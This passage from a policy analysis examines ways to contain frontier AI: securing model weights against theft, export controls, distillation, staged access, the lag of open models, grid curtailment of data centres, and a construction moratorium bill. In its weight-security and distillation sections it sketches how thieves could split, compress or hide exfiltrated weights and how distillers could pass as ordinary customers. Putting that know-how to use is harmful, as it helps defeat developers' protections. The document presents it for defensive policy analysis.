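The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the official version of this argument in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS reasoned that even one leak could be extremely harmful, because a terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights might permanently have the model's full abilities. It also thought leaks were likely, because weights are easy to copy.

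A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, ban a customer, fix a fault or switch the model off. It can do none of this with a stolen copy. The thief can also retrain the copy to remove its safeguards, such as its refusal to help someone make a nerve agent. The developer may not know about the theft, because the original file stays in place.

### The size of the file

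Stolen weights can be copied and sent anywhere in the world. BIS warned that this can happen "instantaneously", but the weights of a frontier model, unlike most files, are so large that connection speed noticeably affects how long they take to send.

The size of the file is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) times the number of bits that store each one. If *P* is the number of parameters, *b* the bits per parameter and *r* the speed of the connection in bits per second, sending the file takes

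*T* = *P* × *b* / *r*

A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. Sending it takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, a common speed for a server, and about nine days at 10 megabits a second, which is slower than many home connections.

Companies rarely disclose how many parameters their closed models have, but open models give an idea of the scale. The investor Tunguz puts Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, at 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 2.4 trillion.

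| Model | File size | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 8 bits | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 9 days |
| 1 trillion parameters, 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 7 minutes | 5 days |
| 2.8 trillion parameters, 8 bits | 2.8 TB | 37 minutes | 26 days |

A thief copying model weights over a network can go no faster than the slowest link, so a tight enough cap on outgoing traffic limits the speed of the theft. The cap barely affects the developer's service if customers mostly want text. A 500-word reply is about 3 kilobytes, so a 10-megabit-per-second connection can carry about 400 of them a second. Anthropic adopted this defence in May 2025, when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4 and announced early limits on traffic leaving the systems that hold its weights.

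The cap has to cover all the traffic leaving the site, not just each machine's, because a thief who controls 100 servers, each limited to 10 megabits a second, can send a different hundredth of the file from each and finish in a little over two hours. Capping the whole site is harder for a large company. A billion replies a day at 3 kilobytes each add up to 3 terabytes, three times the size of the file in the example, and pictures and video need far more. A thief could hide the weights in that traffic unless the developer keeps them behind internal barriers, each with its own cap, and checks what passes through.

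Slowing a theft also helps the defender only if someone notices it. An intelligence service might be willing to wait three months for a file to leak out at 1 megabit a second. It can shorten the wait by compressing the weights to 4 bits per parameter, usually with some loss of quality. The cap also doesn't stop an employee who can plug in a drive, since a terabyte fits on one smaller than a matchbox.

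### How secure the weights are

The best-known scale for this kind of security comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues listed 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker the developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
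| SL1 | An amateur |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider |
| SL4 | A leading state's cyber agency on a routine operation |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies on a top-priority operation |

RAND pictured the attacker at security level 3 (SL3) as about ten people with up to a million dollars, and the attacker at SL5 as about a thousand people with up to a billion. Its advice included keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer employees access to them, and hardening every program that can read them. RAND did not think any company could reach SL5 at the time, and expected it to take new research and help from national security agencies.

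Developers publicly claim security well below SL5. Anthropic said its 2025 measures protected against most attackers outside governments, but did not claim they would stop a state that singled it out or an employee with unusual skill and access. When it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5 is not yet achievable. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels directly and recommends higher ones as models become more dangerous, but does not claim that the company has met them. Outsiders have trouble checking these statements because publishing the details would help attackers.

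These claims leave out governments that are short of training chips, which would gain the most from stealing a model and can afford an SL4 or SL5 operation. A criminal gang has easier ways to make money than stealing a model that needs a few dozen expensive chips to run.

### The only US licence requirement for closed weights

From January 2025 to November 2026, US export regulations included a licence requirement for the weights of advanced closed models, meaning models whose developers don't publish the weights. The requirement was part of the AI Diffusion Rule and was listed under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091.

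The entry covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A developer needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and BIS would normally refuse unless the destination was one of 18 close allies. Companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country did not need a licence, even for data centres elsewhere, if the recipient met certain security conditions. China and other countries under a US arms embargo stayed off limits. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on advanced chips subject to US export law.

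4E091 covered lawful transfers of model weights, such as a developer storing its model in a foreign data centre to give nearby customers a faster service. An export control can't stop theft directly, because thieves don't apply for licences. But each copy gives an attacker another target, and the rule would have kept copies out of places with weak security. It imposed no matching security duty within the United States, so a developer could have left its weights on a badly protected server in California without breaking the rule.

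BIS chose training compute as a proxy for a model's abilities and admitted that better measures might appear. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, BIS believed that no existing model had reached the threshold when it issued the rule. Later models show how rough the proxy was. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 a month later. Epoch labels both figures speculative. If they are right, xAI would have needed a licence to export Grok 4's weights, but OpenAI would not have needed one for GPT-5, which ranks higher on Epoch's index. Half a year after Grok 4, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored about as well with roughly 1% of the compute.

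Companies never had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, because BIS dropped enforcement before the 15 May 2025 deadline, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. The remote-access rule of November 2026 then removed 4E091 and its provision on weights trained abroad, according to Holland & Knight. So there is no evidence of how well a licence requirement for weights works.

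Some older export controls still apply. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes "catch-all" controls on exporting any item, including software, that the exporter knows will help someone build missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Because these controls depend on what the exporter knows about a particular recipient, they can't block exports of a whole class of models. Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, went further in one respect by requiring developers to report who held the weights of their most powerful models and how they protected them, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

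### Distillation

Someone who wants a model's abilities doesn't always need its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a more capable model a large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own weaker model to give similar ones. The resulting model is not an exact copy, and it is usually best at the kinds of task the questions covered.

Even perfect security for the weights would not prevent this, because the answers leave through the service that customers pay for. A cap on traffic would not prevent it either, because a million 500-word answers take up only 3 gigabytes, about a three-hundredth of the trillion-parameter file, and would pass through a 10-megabit-per-second connection in 40 minutes.

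To stop distillation, a developer has to know who its customers are and recognise when they are collecting training data. It can limit how many questions each account can send, look for accounts that send similar questions in bulk, or hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training. But a distiller can look like a group of ordinary customers. Ten thousand accounts can collect a million answers a day by sending a hundred questions each, and many honest customers send more than a hundred.

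*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists other possible remedies, including watermarks (hidden patterns in a model's output), registries of models' origins, and liability under intellectual property law. These might help a developer prove that a rival had copied its model, but by then the rival already has the model's abilities and may be in a country whose courts won't act. The paper also lists sealed areas of a chip that hide the weights from whoever operates the machine. These could help against theft but not distillation, which doesn't require access to the weights.

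Chip controls hinder distillation more than weight theft, because only distillation requires training a model. But a developer with fewer chips has more reason to save compute by training on a stronger model's answers, so blocking distillation matters more when chips are restricted.

### Giving access in stages

A developer can also keep the weights where they are and restrict who may use the model, or which of its abilities they may use. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It classed Astra as its first model to reach "Critical" for cyber abilities, the top level in its safety framework, and reserved the full cyber functions for a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic had already released Claude Mythos, another model with strong hacking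 skills, only to selected organisations.

The main purpose of staged access is to give defenders a head start. A model that finds security holes in software can help the owner fix them or help a criminal break in, so it matters who gets it first. Staged access also makes distillation harder, because a rival can't train on answers the model refuses to give.

Limiting a model's restricted version to trusted organisations doesn't reduce the damage from a theft. If the restricted and public versions share the same weights and differ only in their safeguards, a thief who copies either one gets the dangerous functions. Each trusted organisation is also another possible way in, because an attacker who takes over one of its accounts can use the restricted version until someone notices.

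In 4E091, BIS also preferred giving access to advanced models over exporting their weights. It placed no new restriction on using the models through apps or over the internet, so a company in a country that couldn't receive the weights could still have been a customer. BIS hoped this would spread the benefits while leaving time to study each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread around the world. But developers decide whether to restrict access, and a company that does so gives up revenue while its competitors catch up. The restriction also loses most of its value once someone publishes a model with the same abilities.

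### Publishing the weights

Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, so a limit on publication has to work before release. US export law does little to limit publication. According to LawAI, the regulations generally don't cover software that its owner has made public without restricting further distribution. BIS also explicitly exempted published weights from 4E091. The US government would probably need a new law to review models before publication.

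One country's law would also miss many important models. Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen, which are among the strongest open models, all come from Chinese companies, so anyone could still download them if the United States banned the publication of powerful models. The United States can make such models harder to train by restricting chips, but it cannot forbid Chinese companies to publish model weights.

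Supporters of restriction argue mainly that publishing a model's weights is irreversible, while a developer that waits can still publish later. If testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model, its developer can withdraw the model, but a month after an open model's release, copies are already on thousands of machines. Safeguards on open models offer little protection, because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found in 2025 that training on a few dozen examples can remove them in minutes.

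Waiting to release model weights has drawbacks. Small research groups use open weights to study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small firms use them for products such as translation tools. Governments and independent researchers can examine a published model without asking its developer for permission. BIS did not restrict open models in 2025. It concluded that "for now" these benefits outweighed the risks, partly because it knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

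Gomes makes the stronger claim that restriction can make the world less safe. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs, so most countries can't train a frontier model or even run one domestically. He argues that if they also lose access to open models, they will depend on a few foreign companies, turn to suppliers outside Western rules, or use models in secret. Activity that could be partly monitored would then move to places where it can't be monitored at all.

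The claim about dependence is well supported, but it concerns who has power over AI more than how safe AI is. The evidence that restriction drives use underground is weaker. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using public chatbots against company policy. These are cases of people evading hardware limits and workplace rules, and neither is evidence of what people would do if developers stopped publishing powerful weights. People who run open models on their own computers are also already unsupervised, so driving that use underground would lose little monitoring.

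Gomes also objects that users can remove the safeguards of closed models, as critics say they can with open ones. Many companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. Researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this way with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI, unlike the publisher of an open model, can inspect the examples a customer submits, delete the altered model or stop offering the service.

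His alternative is to allow open weights and rely on controls built into the chips. If such controls existed at scale, they would address much of the case for restriction, but a published model would still run on older chips that lack them.

### How far behind open models are

The lag between closed and open models determines how long any of these protections can last. Epoch AI measures this lag with an index that combines many tests into one score. In May 2026, it reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average difference on the index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

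For example, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That is between two closed models from November 2025, GPT-5.1 (149.7) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), so Kimi was about five months behind. The uncertainty range around each score is about ten points wide, so the average lag is more reliable than any single comparison.

AISI found a longer but shrinking lag in hacking skills. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The tests included individual hacking tasks and attacks on simulated networks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, and the open models were much cheaper to run.

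The two organisations report opposite trends. Epoch AI had earlier measured a lag of three months, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The results are compatible, because open developers can catch up in hacking while falling a little further behind in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly, on which open developers were about seven months behind.

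The true lag may be longer than most of these figures. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated that such tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. On that estimate, a lag measured at four months on public tests could be close to eight. The same analysis cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers may rent open models from companies that serve degraded versions.

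A lag in months also doesn't show how far ahead the best closed model is today. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 points on another index, had matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By that month, the closed Claude Fable 5 had reached 60 points. When progress is fast, a lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability.

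The lag between closed and open models limits what a developer can achieve by guarding its weights. If it protects a model perfectly and someone publishes an equally capable one five months later, it has delayed general access to that capability by five months. BIS applied this reasoning in 4E091 when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, on the grounds that nobody would have a reason to divert them. Staged access also stops limiting who has a capability once an open model matches it. In June 2026, AISI's Andrew Strait estimated that open models were perhaps five to seven months behind the frontier, and Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that open models could soon have cyber abilities similar to those of Mythos.

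Five months is long enough to repair many of the security holes that a new model finds, though probably not those in old hospital equipment or factory controls that nobody updates. The delay matters less to a criminal group, which can wait for the open version. A state competing for a military or scientific lead has much more reason to steal the weights, because if it can break in once, it may be able to do so again and get each new model without waiting for an open version.

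## The case for using electricity supply

Weight security determines who holds a model, and chip controls mostly determine which machines a developer can get next. Machines in operation need a constant supply of electricity, and most get it from a utility that a government already regulates.

Large data centres are hard to hide, since a site that draws as much power as a city needs its own substation and high-voltage lines. They can't be moved, and they take years to build, so the authorities can learn about a site well before any model runs there. Officials already decide whether a site may connect to the grid, on what terms, and who loses power in an emergency, and a government could add conditions about AI to those decisions.

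Supporters see electricity supply as an extra layer of protection that would fail for different reasons from the others. A large cluster of smuggled chips, for example, still needs a lot of power. Supporters don't claim that electricity could do the job alone. Anyone can buy a generator, so it is not a chokepoint. The approach is weakest against a thief running one copy of a stolen model, who uses too little electricity for a utility to notice.

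### How a large site gets its power

In much of the United States, a regional grid operator runs the high-voltage network and the wholesale electricity market. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates most of these operators. The largest, PJM, covers 13 states and Washington, DC.

FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) describes how a large load, meaning a customer big enough to need its own grid study, connects in PJM's region. The developer applies to the local utility, which checks whether its lines can carry the extra demand. PJM then examines the effect on the wider network. The two studies estimate what upgrades the grid needs, how much they will cost and when the site can connect.

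If a request goes through PJM's own queue, the customer pays for the upgrades that the request requires. But utilities plan many upgrades themselves and spread the cost over all the customers in their area. Buckeye, an electricity cooperative, told FERC that about 10 gigawatts of growth in the Dominion zone, driven largely by data centres, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM.

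The customer also needs either firm or interruptible service. With firm service, the grid operator has to plan enough lines and power plants to supply the site even in the worst hour of the year. With interruptible service, which the industry calls non-firm, the site uses spare capacity and cuts back when the operator tells it to. Developers accept interruptible service mainly because they can connect sooner. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), a grid operator in the central United States, offers it for up to seven years while a site waits for upgrades or new power plants.

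### Energy over a year and capacity at the peak

Interruptible service works because a grid can be short of capacity for a few hours a year and have plenty of energy the rest of the time. Capacity is the most power that plants can supply at one moment, and energy is the total electricity that customers use over a period. A data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year (100 × 8,760 hours) and also adds 100 megawatts to the demand that the grid has to meet on the hottest afternoon of the summer.

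PJM buys capacity in advance through auctions. Its July 2026 auction, for 2028–29, fell 6,831 megawatts short of what it needs for reliable supply, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction*. If the 100-megawatt data centre shut down for the 22 hours of the year when supply is tightest, it would free 100 megawatts of capacity in those hours but give up only 0.25% of its yearly energy. This is why cutting so little energy use could make room for 76 gigawatts on the American grid, an estimate Ostrovsky cites from *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University.

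A developer loses little computing when power is curtailed to protect the grid. A hundred-day training run would finish less than a day late even if all 22 hours of curtailment fell within it. A government that wanted to slow training would have to restrict energy for months.

Raising the price of capacity wouldn't do much either. PJM has proposed a special purchase of new capacity at an average price of up to $555 per megawatt per day. At that price, a one-gigawatt site would pay about $200 million a year, which is small next to the $32 billion cost of building OpenAI's Abilene site.

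### Five uses of energy regulation

The mildest way to use electricity supply is to require disclosure. A company that asks for 500 megawatts already has to tell the utility where and when it wants the power. A regulator could also ask who will rent the chips, whether they will train frontier models on them, and what backup generators the site has. Officials would then know which sites matter before an emergency, but they could misuse a list of customers for surveillance or political favours.

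Hydro-Québec, a utility owned by the province of Quebec, already asks customers whether they will use its electricity for blockchain computing. It has a separate tariff for businesses that devote at least 50 kilowatts to cryptocurrency mining or similar blockchain work. It can refuse a connection request that contains incomplete or incorrect information. If a customer declares another use and Hydro-Québec discovers blockchain computing within five years of switching on the power, the customer must pay different connection costs.

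This is the closest precedent for classifying AI workloads, but mining is easier to recognise than frontier training. Bitcoin mining machines can do little else, while AI chips can switch between training and serving customers.

Someone would therefore have to check what companies disclose. Grid operators are not equipped to judge AI models, but they could rely on another agency. Utilities often wait for a building inspector's approval before switching on the power to a new building, and they could likewise wait for an AI safety or cybersecurity agency to inspect a data centre's customer records and test its shutdown procedures. Companies that run the North American high-voltage grid already face audits and spot checks of their reliability and cybersecurity. But those inspectors examine grid equipment, and it is harder to find out what a cluster of chips is computing.

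A company has more reason to cooperate if its grid connection depends on doing so. Ireland's energy regulator requires new data centres to provide enough generation or storage capacity to match their demand, and to cover 80% of their yearly use with new renewable electricity. Singapore's government makes companies compete for permission to build data centres. A recent round offered at least 200 megawatts, with more available for projects using new types of green energy.

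Both countries show that a government can make access to power conditional on public goals. Neither government asks what models a site will run. Conditions can send developers elsewhere, and many that couldn't build in Singapore have gone across the border to Johor in Malaysia.

After a site opens, a regulator could monitor it for changes. SPP requires large loads to send it readings of their demand in real time. In the European Union, data centres with more than 500 kilowatts of computing equipment report their energy use, water use and waste heat every year. These data can reveal an undeclared expansion but are much less useful for working out what the chips are doing. Training runs can make a site's demand rise and fall as thousands of chips compute and exchange results in step, but batteries can smooth out the pattern. A new model with dangerous abilities may also use no more power than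 its predecessor.

The strongest use is emergency curtailment, because grid operators already disconnect customers when supply runs short. In February 2021 the Texas operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to cut off about 20,000 megawatts of demand at the worst point of a winter storm, according to a joint inquiry by FERC and NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Kazakhstan's state electricity company has cut off cryptocurrency miners specifically. Hydro-Québec can make its blockchain customers reduce demand to 5% of their recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Using all 300 hours would reduce their yearly energy use by about 3%. Google has agreed with several American utilities to cut up to 1,000 megawatts of data-centre demand at critical times.

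The existing powers deal with electricity shortages and physical hazards. A grid operator that sees a data centre drawing its normal amount of electricity has no reason to intervene, whatever the models inside are doing. An equivalent power for AI emergencies would need a legal definition of the emergency, an agency able to certify the danger, a time limit and some form of review.

### What US regulators can do now

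American regulators have been rewriting their rules for large loads because demand is growing faster than supply. PJM forecast in 2025 that its peak demand would rise by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, and that data centres would account for 30 of them.

The Energy Department asked FERC in October 2025 to consider common rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts, according to POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules*. On 18 June 2026, FERC responded with separate orders telling each of the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify its existing rules or propose new ones. FERC said it aimed to connect large users faster and protect other customers from the cost.

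The orders did not themselves change any operator's rules, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out. They also left out regions without such an operator, where FERC may still act separately, according to White & Case. But Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

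In the order to PJM, FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer that needs at least 50 megawatts at a single site and connects at more than 69 kilovolts. It left sites that share a connection with a power plant to a separate case. Both car factories and data centres can meet the suggested definition, which does not depend on what a data centre computes.

Fifty megawatts can power about 28,600 H100s, by Epoch AI's conversion from chips to data-centre power. That is nearly 40 times the 750 H100s in the November chip rule. At half their rated speed, those 28,600 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three months. A 50-megawatt threshold would catch a site that could train a recent frontier model quickly, but not one that only ran a few hundred copies of such a model. A developer could also avoid the threshold by linking several smaller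 sites, each below it.

PJM announced its own plan in July 2026. It proposed a mandatory registry of large loads and, from June 2027, a special service for new large loads that didn't bring enough generating capacity with them. PJM could have curtailed these customers ahead of a grid emergency and would have paid them for it, according to National Law Review's *PJM's Proposal to FERC Targets Data Centers and Other Large Load Customers* (2026).

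On 9 October FERC approved the registry but rejected most of the plan, including the curtailment rules. Data centres mostly buy electricity as retail customers, and under US law the states regulate retail service. T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'* quotes FERC's finding that parts of the plan appeared to dictate "which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed" and to set a retail rate. FERC also thought the plan appeared to discriminate against large loads.

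The registry began on 12 October. Utilities must report customers of 50 megawatts or more. Each entry includes the site's location, capacity supply and schedule for increasing demand. PJM can use this information to plan, but it can't make data centres cut back before homes, hospitals or schools, as Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* explains. Commissioner David Rosner agreed that data centres without critical functions should lose power first in an emergency, but said the states had to make that rule.

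FERC has also avoided giving PJM a clear power to refuse connections. PJM's independent market monitor filed a complaint in November 2025, arguing that connecting data centres without enough capacity to serve them would make supply less reliable for everyone else. RTO Insider reported that FERC denied the complaint.

*Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that all six grid operators answered FERC's June orders on 16 November 2026. PJM's filing would require a study for any proposed increase above a registered site's recorded demand. It also proposed new types of transmission service, which FERC regulates, for customers willing to limit their use of the grid. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) reports that these customers would have to show they could reduce demand within five minutes of being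 told to. PJM would suspend the service for 120 days after a first failure and end it after a second.

ISO New England would require customers that want firm service to bring new power supply, much as Ireland does. SPP proposed a service that would cut a site's demand to zero whenever the local price rose above $25 per megawatt-hour, far below the price triggers other operators chose. A site on that service could lose many more hours of computing than one that stops only in emergencies. But the service would be voluntary, and SPP would offer it only where the grid needed no upgrades. These are proposals, and PJM has asked for several of its changes to take effect on 16 March 2027.

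SPP already has a more direct control, because rules that FERC accepted in January 2026 require large loads to give it a way to disconnect them remotely. The equipment could be used in an AI emergency as well as a power shortage, but SPP may use it only to keep the grid reliable.

Texas shows what a state can require of large electricity users. Most of the state is on a separate grid, run by ERCOT and largely outside FERC's authority. Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, covers sites of 75 megawatts or more. Sites that connect after 2025 must have the arrangements and any equipment needed for the utility to cut their demand when ERCOT orders forced outages. The law exempts certain critical industrial and gas facilities. Applicants for a connection must also disclose their backup generators and any similar request elsewhere in Texas that might lead them to drop the application.

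The Texas law also allows ERCOT, during an energy emergency, to have large sites either start their backup generators or reduce demand. Both relieve the grid, but only reducing demand would help a government trying to stop a model, because the chips keep running if the site switches to diesel.

None of these American rules classifies AI workloads. A regulator could reuse the registry, the meters and the remote switches for AI safety, but would need new legal authority to decide which models or uses justify intervention.

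### Data centres that generate their own power

The main objection to electricity controls is that a developer can avoid the grid, as xAI did with its own generators. In an article summarised by Mondaq, the economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive also find that developers are using off-grid projects to bypass the usual connection process.

In early 2026, the research firm Cleanview counted 46 planned American data centres whose developers intended to build their own power plants. Their combined capacity was about 56 gigawatts, roughly 30% of all planned data-centre capacity. Developers often abandon or shrink announced projects, and some want their own plant only until a grid connection is ready. Even so, a rule covering only grid power would miss a good part of the industry.

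But many sites with their own generation remain connected to the grid. Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) gives the example of a 1,000-megawatt load next to a 900-megawatt power plant. Under an option that FERC ordered PJM to create, the site could buy just 100 megawatts of firm service from the grid. If it were then ordered to stop using grid power, it would still have 90% of its supply.

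Such a site still gets some benefit from the grid. FERC found that all co-located loads, meaning those attached to a grid-connected power plant, must pay for services that keep the system stable and restart it after a blackout. They must pay even when they draw no energy, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads*. But a customer that accepts interruptible service avoids the charge for generating capacity because PJM doesn't have to plan power plants for it, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.

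FERC has also limited how much a site can reduce its grid charges with generators behind its own meter. Suppose a data centre uses 200 megawatts and generates 150 itself. If it could subtract all its own generation, PJM would treat it as a 50-megawatt customer. Under PJM's November proposal, it could subtract only 50 megawatts, so it would count as a 150-megawatt customer. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) describes an exemption for certain plants that supply both heat and power, if the factory they serve stops when the generator does. A data centre that could switch to the grid wouldn't qualify. The limit gives some developers a reason to leave the grid, because it raises the cost of staying connected.

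A fully off-grid site avoids grid rules but still needs fuel, equipment and pollution permits. Most of the large projects plan to burn natural gas. FERC reviews proposals for new interstate gas pipelines, so a site that needs one depends on a federal decision. Federal control is weaker if a pipeline already runs nearby. Makholm and Olive describe the interstate pipeline system as highly competitive, and a developer refused by one gas supplier can look for another.

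Large gas turbines are closer to a chokepoint, because GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi make most of the world's supply and buyers can wait years for one. But developers who can't wait use smaller turbines, engines or fuel cells, which more companies make. A government could restrict purchases of all this equipment or require sellers to report them, but existing rules on generators have other purposes.

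Air-quality rules apply whether or not a site uses the grid. A regulator can refuse a permit to a gas plant that would pollute too much, or fine a company that runs a plant without a permit. But these rules limit emissions, so a developer can satisfy them with cleaner equipment and keep the same number of chips running. Enforcement can also come too late, as it may have with xAI, which is suspected of running turbines before it had permits.

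Backup generators create a similar gap at sites that do use the grid. The Energy Department estimates that the United States has more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, some of it outside data centres. In October 2026 it authorised PJM to call on such generators as a last resort before declaring the most serious level of grid emergency. Being able to run for a day without the grid makes a data centre more reliable, but also harder to shut down. An AI emergency law would have to cover the data centre itself and every source of power it can use.

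### Hospitals and other services on the same site

Cutting the power to a building affects every customer inside it. A cloud data centre may hold hospital records, route emergency calls and process payments in the same building as a frontier model. The utility meters only the total demand, so it cannot tell these uses apart. Cutting power to a campus that only trains models is much safer than cutting it to one that rents computing to thousands of businesses.

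Separating AI from essential services isn't enough, because hospitals use AI too. A model that helps doctors read scans may run on the same chips as one a criminal is using to attack a bank. Training is usually easier to interrupt than either, since developers save their progress regularly and can resume from the last copy.

A data centre can reduce the harm from curtailment by putting critical customers on separate circuits, keeping copies of their services at another site, and telling the authorities in advance which machines can stop. Regulators would have to check such claims carefully, because if a single hospital customer protected an entire 500-megawatt campus from curtailment, every developer would have a reason to sign one up. A narrower exemption could cover only the circuits that serve the hospital.

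Cutting power abruptly can also damage equipment or erase records that investigators need, and losing a gigawatt of demand at once can disturb the grid. SPP normally allows large loads to change their demand by no more than 20 megawatts a minute. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would take 50 minutes to shut down.

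## The case for using building and siting permits

An order to cut a data centre's power affects everything running there, including any hospital records systems. A permit decision comes earlier, before the building has customers who could be harmed. Thousands of towns, counties and state agencies already make such decisions, and they can refuse a building without knowing anything about AI models.

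Permitting authorities can refuse a data center or approve it on conditions, such as a noise limit or a duty to report water use. Refusals reduce how much computing power companies can build, so they appeal mainly to people who want to slow the growth of AI capability. Conditions are better suited to containment because they change how a site operates without reducing the amount of computing power.

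### The moratorium bill

A moratorium is a temporary refusal of every project. The broadest American proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 25 March. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), has the same operative text.

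*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, calls the bill a "reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". Sanders argues that Congress is far behind in understanding AI, and that a few billionaires should not decide the technology's future in the meantime. The bill's findings cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%.

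Stopping construction is a blunt way to slow AI, but it is easy to verify. An inspector can see whether a crew is pouring concrete, and nobody has to test a model or count its training operations. A freeze also gives companies a reason to support whatever law would end it.

The bill covers the buildings and equipment that one owner or operator has on a single site or on connected sites. They count as an AI data centre if they are used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. They also count, whatever their use, if they can draw more than 20 megawatts and have either racks that can receive at least 20 kilowatts each or liquid cooling for individual components.

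The rack test separates AI hardware from ordinary servers fairly well. A cabinet of 72 Nvidia chips draws more than five times the 20-kilowatt limit, while a cabinet in an ordinary data centre draws about half the limit. But a large liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting would also count as an AI data centre. An AI site under 20 megawatts can still count too, because the "at scale" test has no minimum size. By Epoch AI's conversion, 20 megawatts can power about 11,400 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under seven months at half their rated speed.

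Under the bill, construction or upgrading of these sites may not "commence or proceed". The word "proceed" means the ban would stop half-finished buildings as well as new ones. The ban on upgrading could also keep a company from replacing old chips with faster ones in a building it already runs, though the bill does not define "upgrade". Existing machines could keep running.

The freeze has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that did all of the following and expressly ended it:

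- required the federal government to review and approve AI products before release;
- prevented AI from displacing workers, and shared the industry's wealth with the public;
- ensured that new AI data centres did not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, that they created union jobs, and that affected communities could reject them.

Only the review of products deals directly with dangerous models. It would come before release, so a developer could still train a model and use it internally without approval. The Energy Secretary would also publish quarterly reports on each site's finances, water, emissions, noise and wages, but the bill doesn't require them to cover which models a site trains or how well it protects their weights.

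The export clause is meant to stop companies from building the same data centres abroad. It would require the Commerce Secretary to ban exports of chips, and of products containing them, for AI data centres in any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have laws that combine government approval of AI products with all the labour and environmental rules on the list, so the clause would at first block exports of AI data-centre hardware to nearly every country, allies as well as China.

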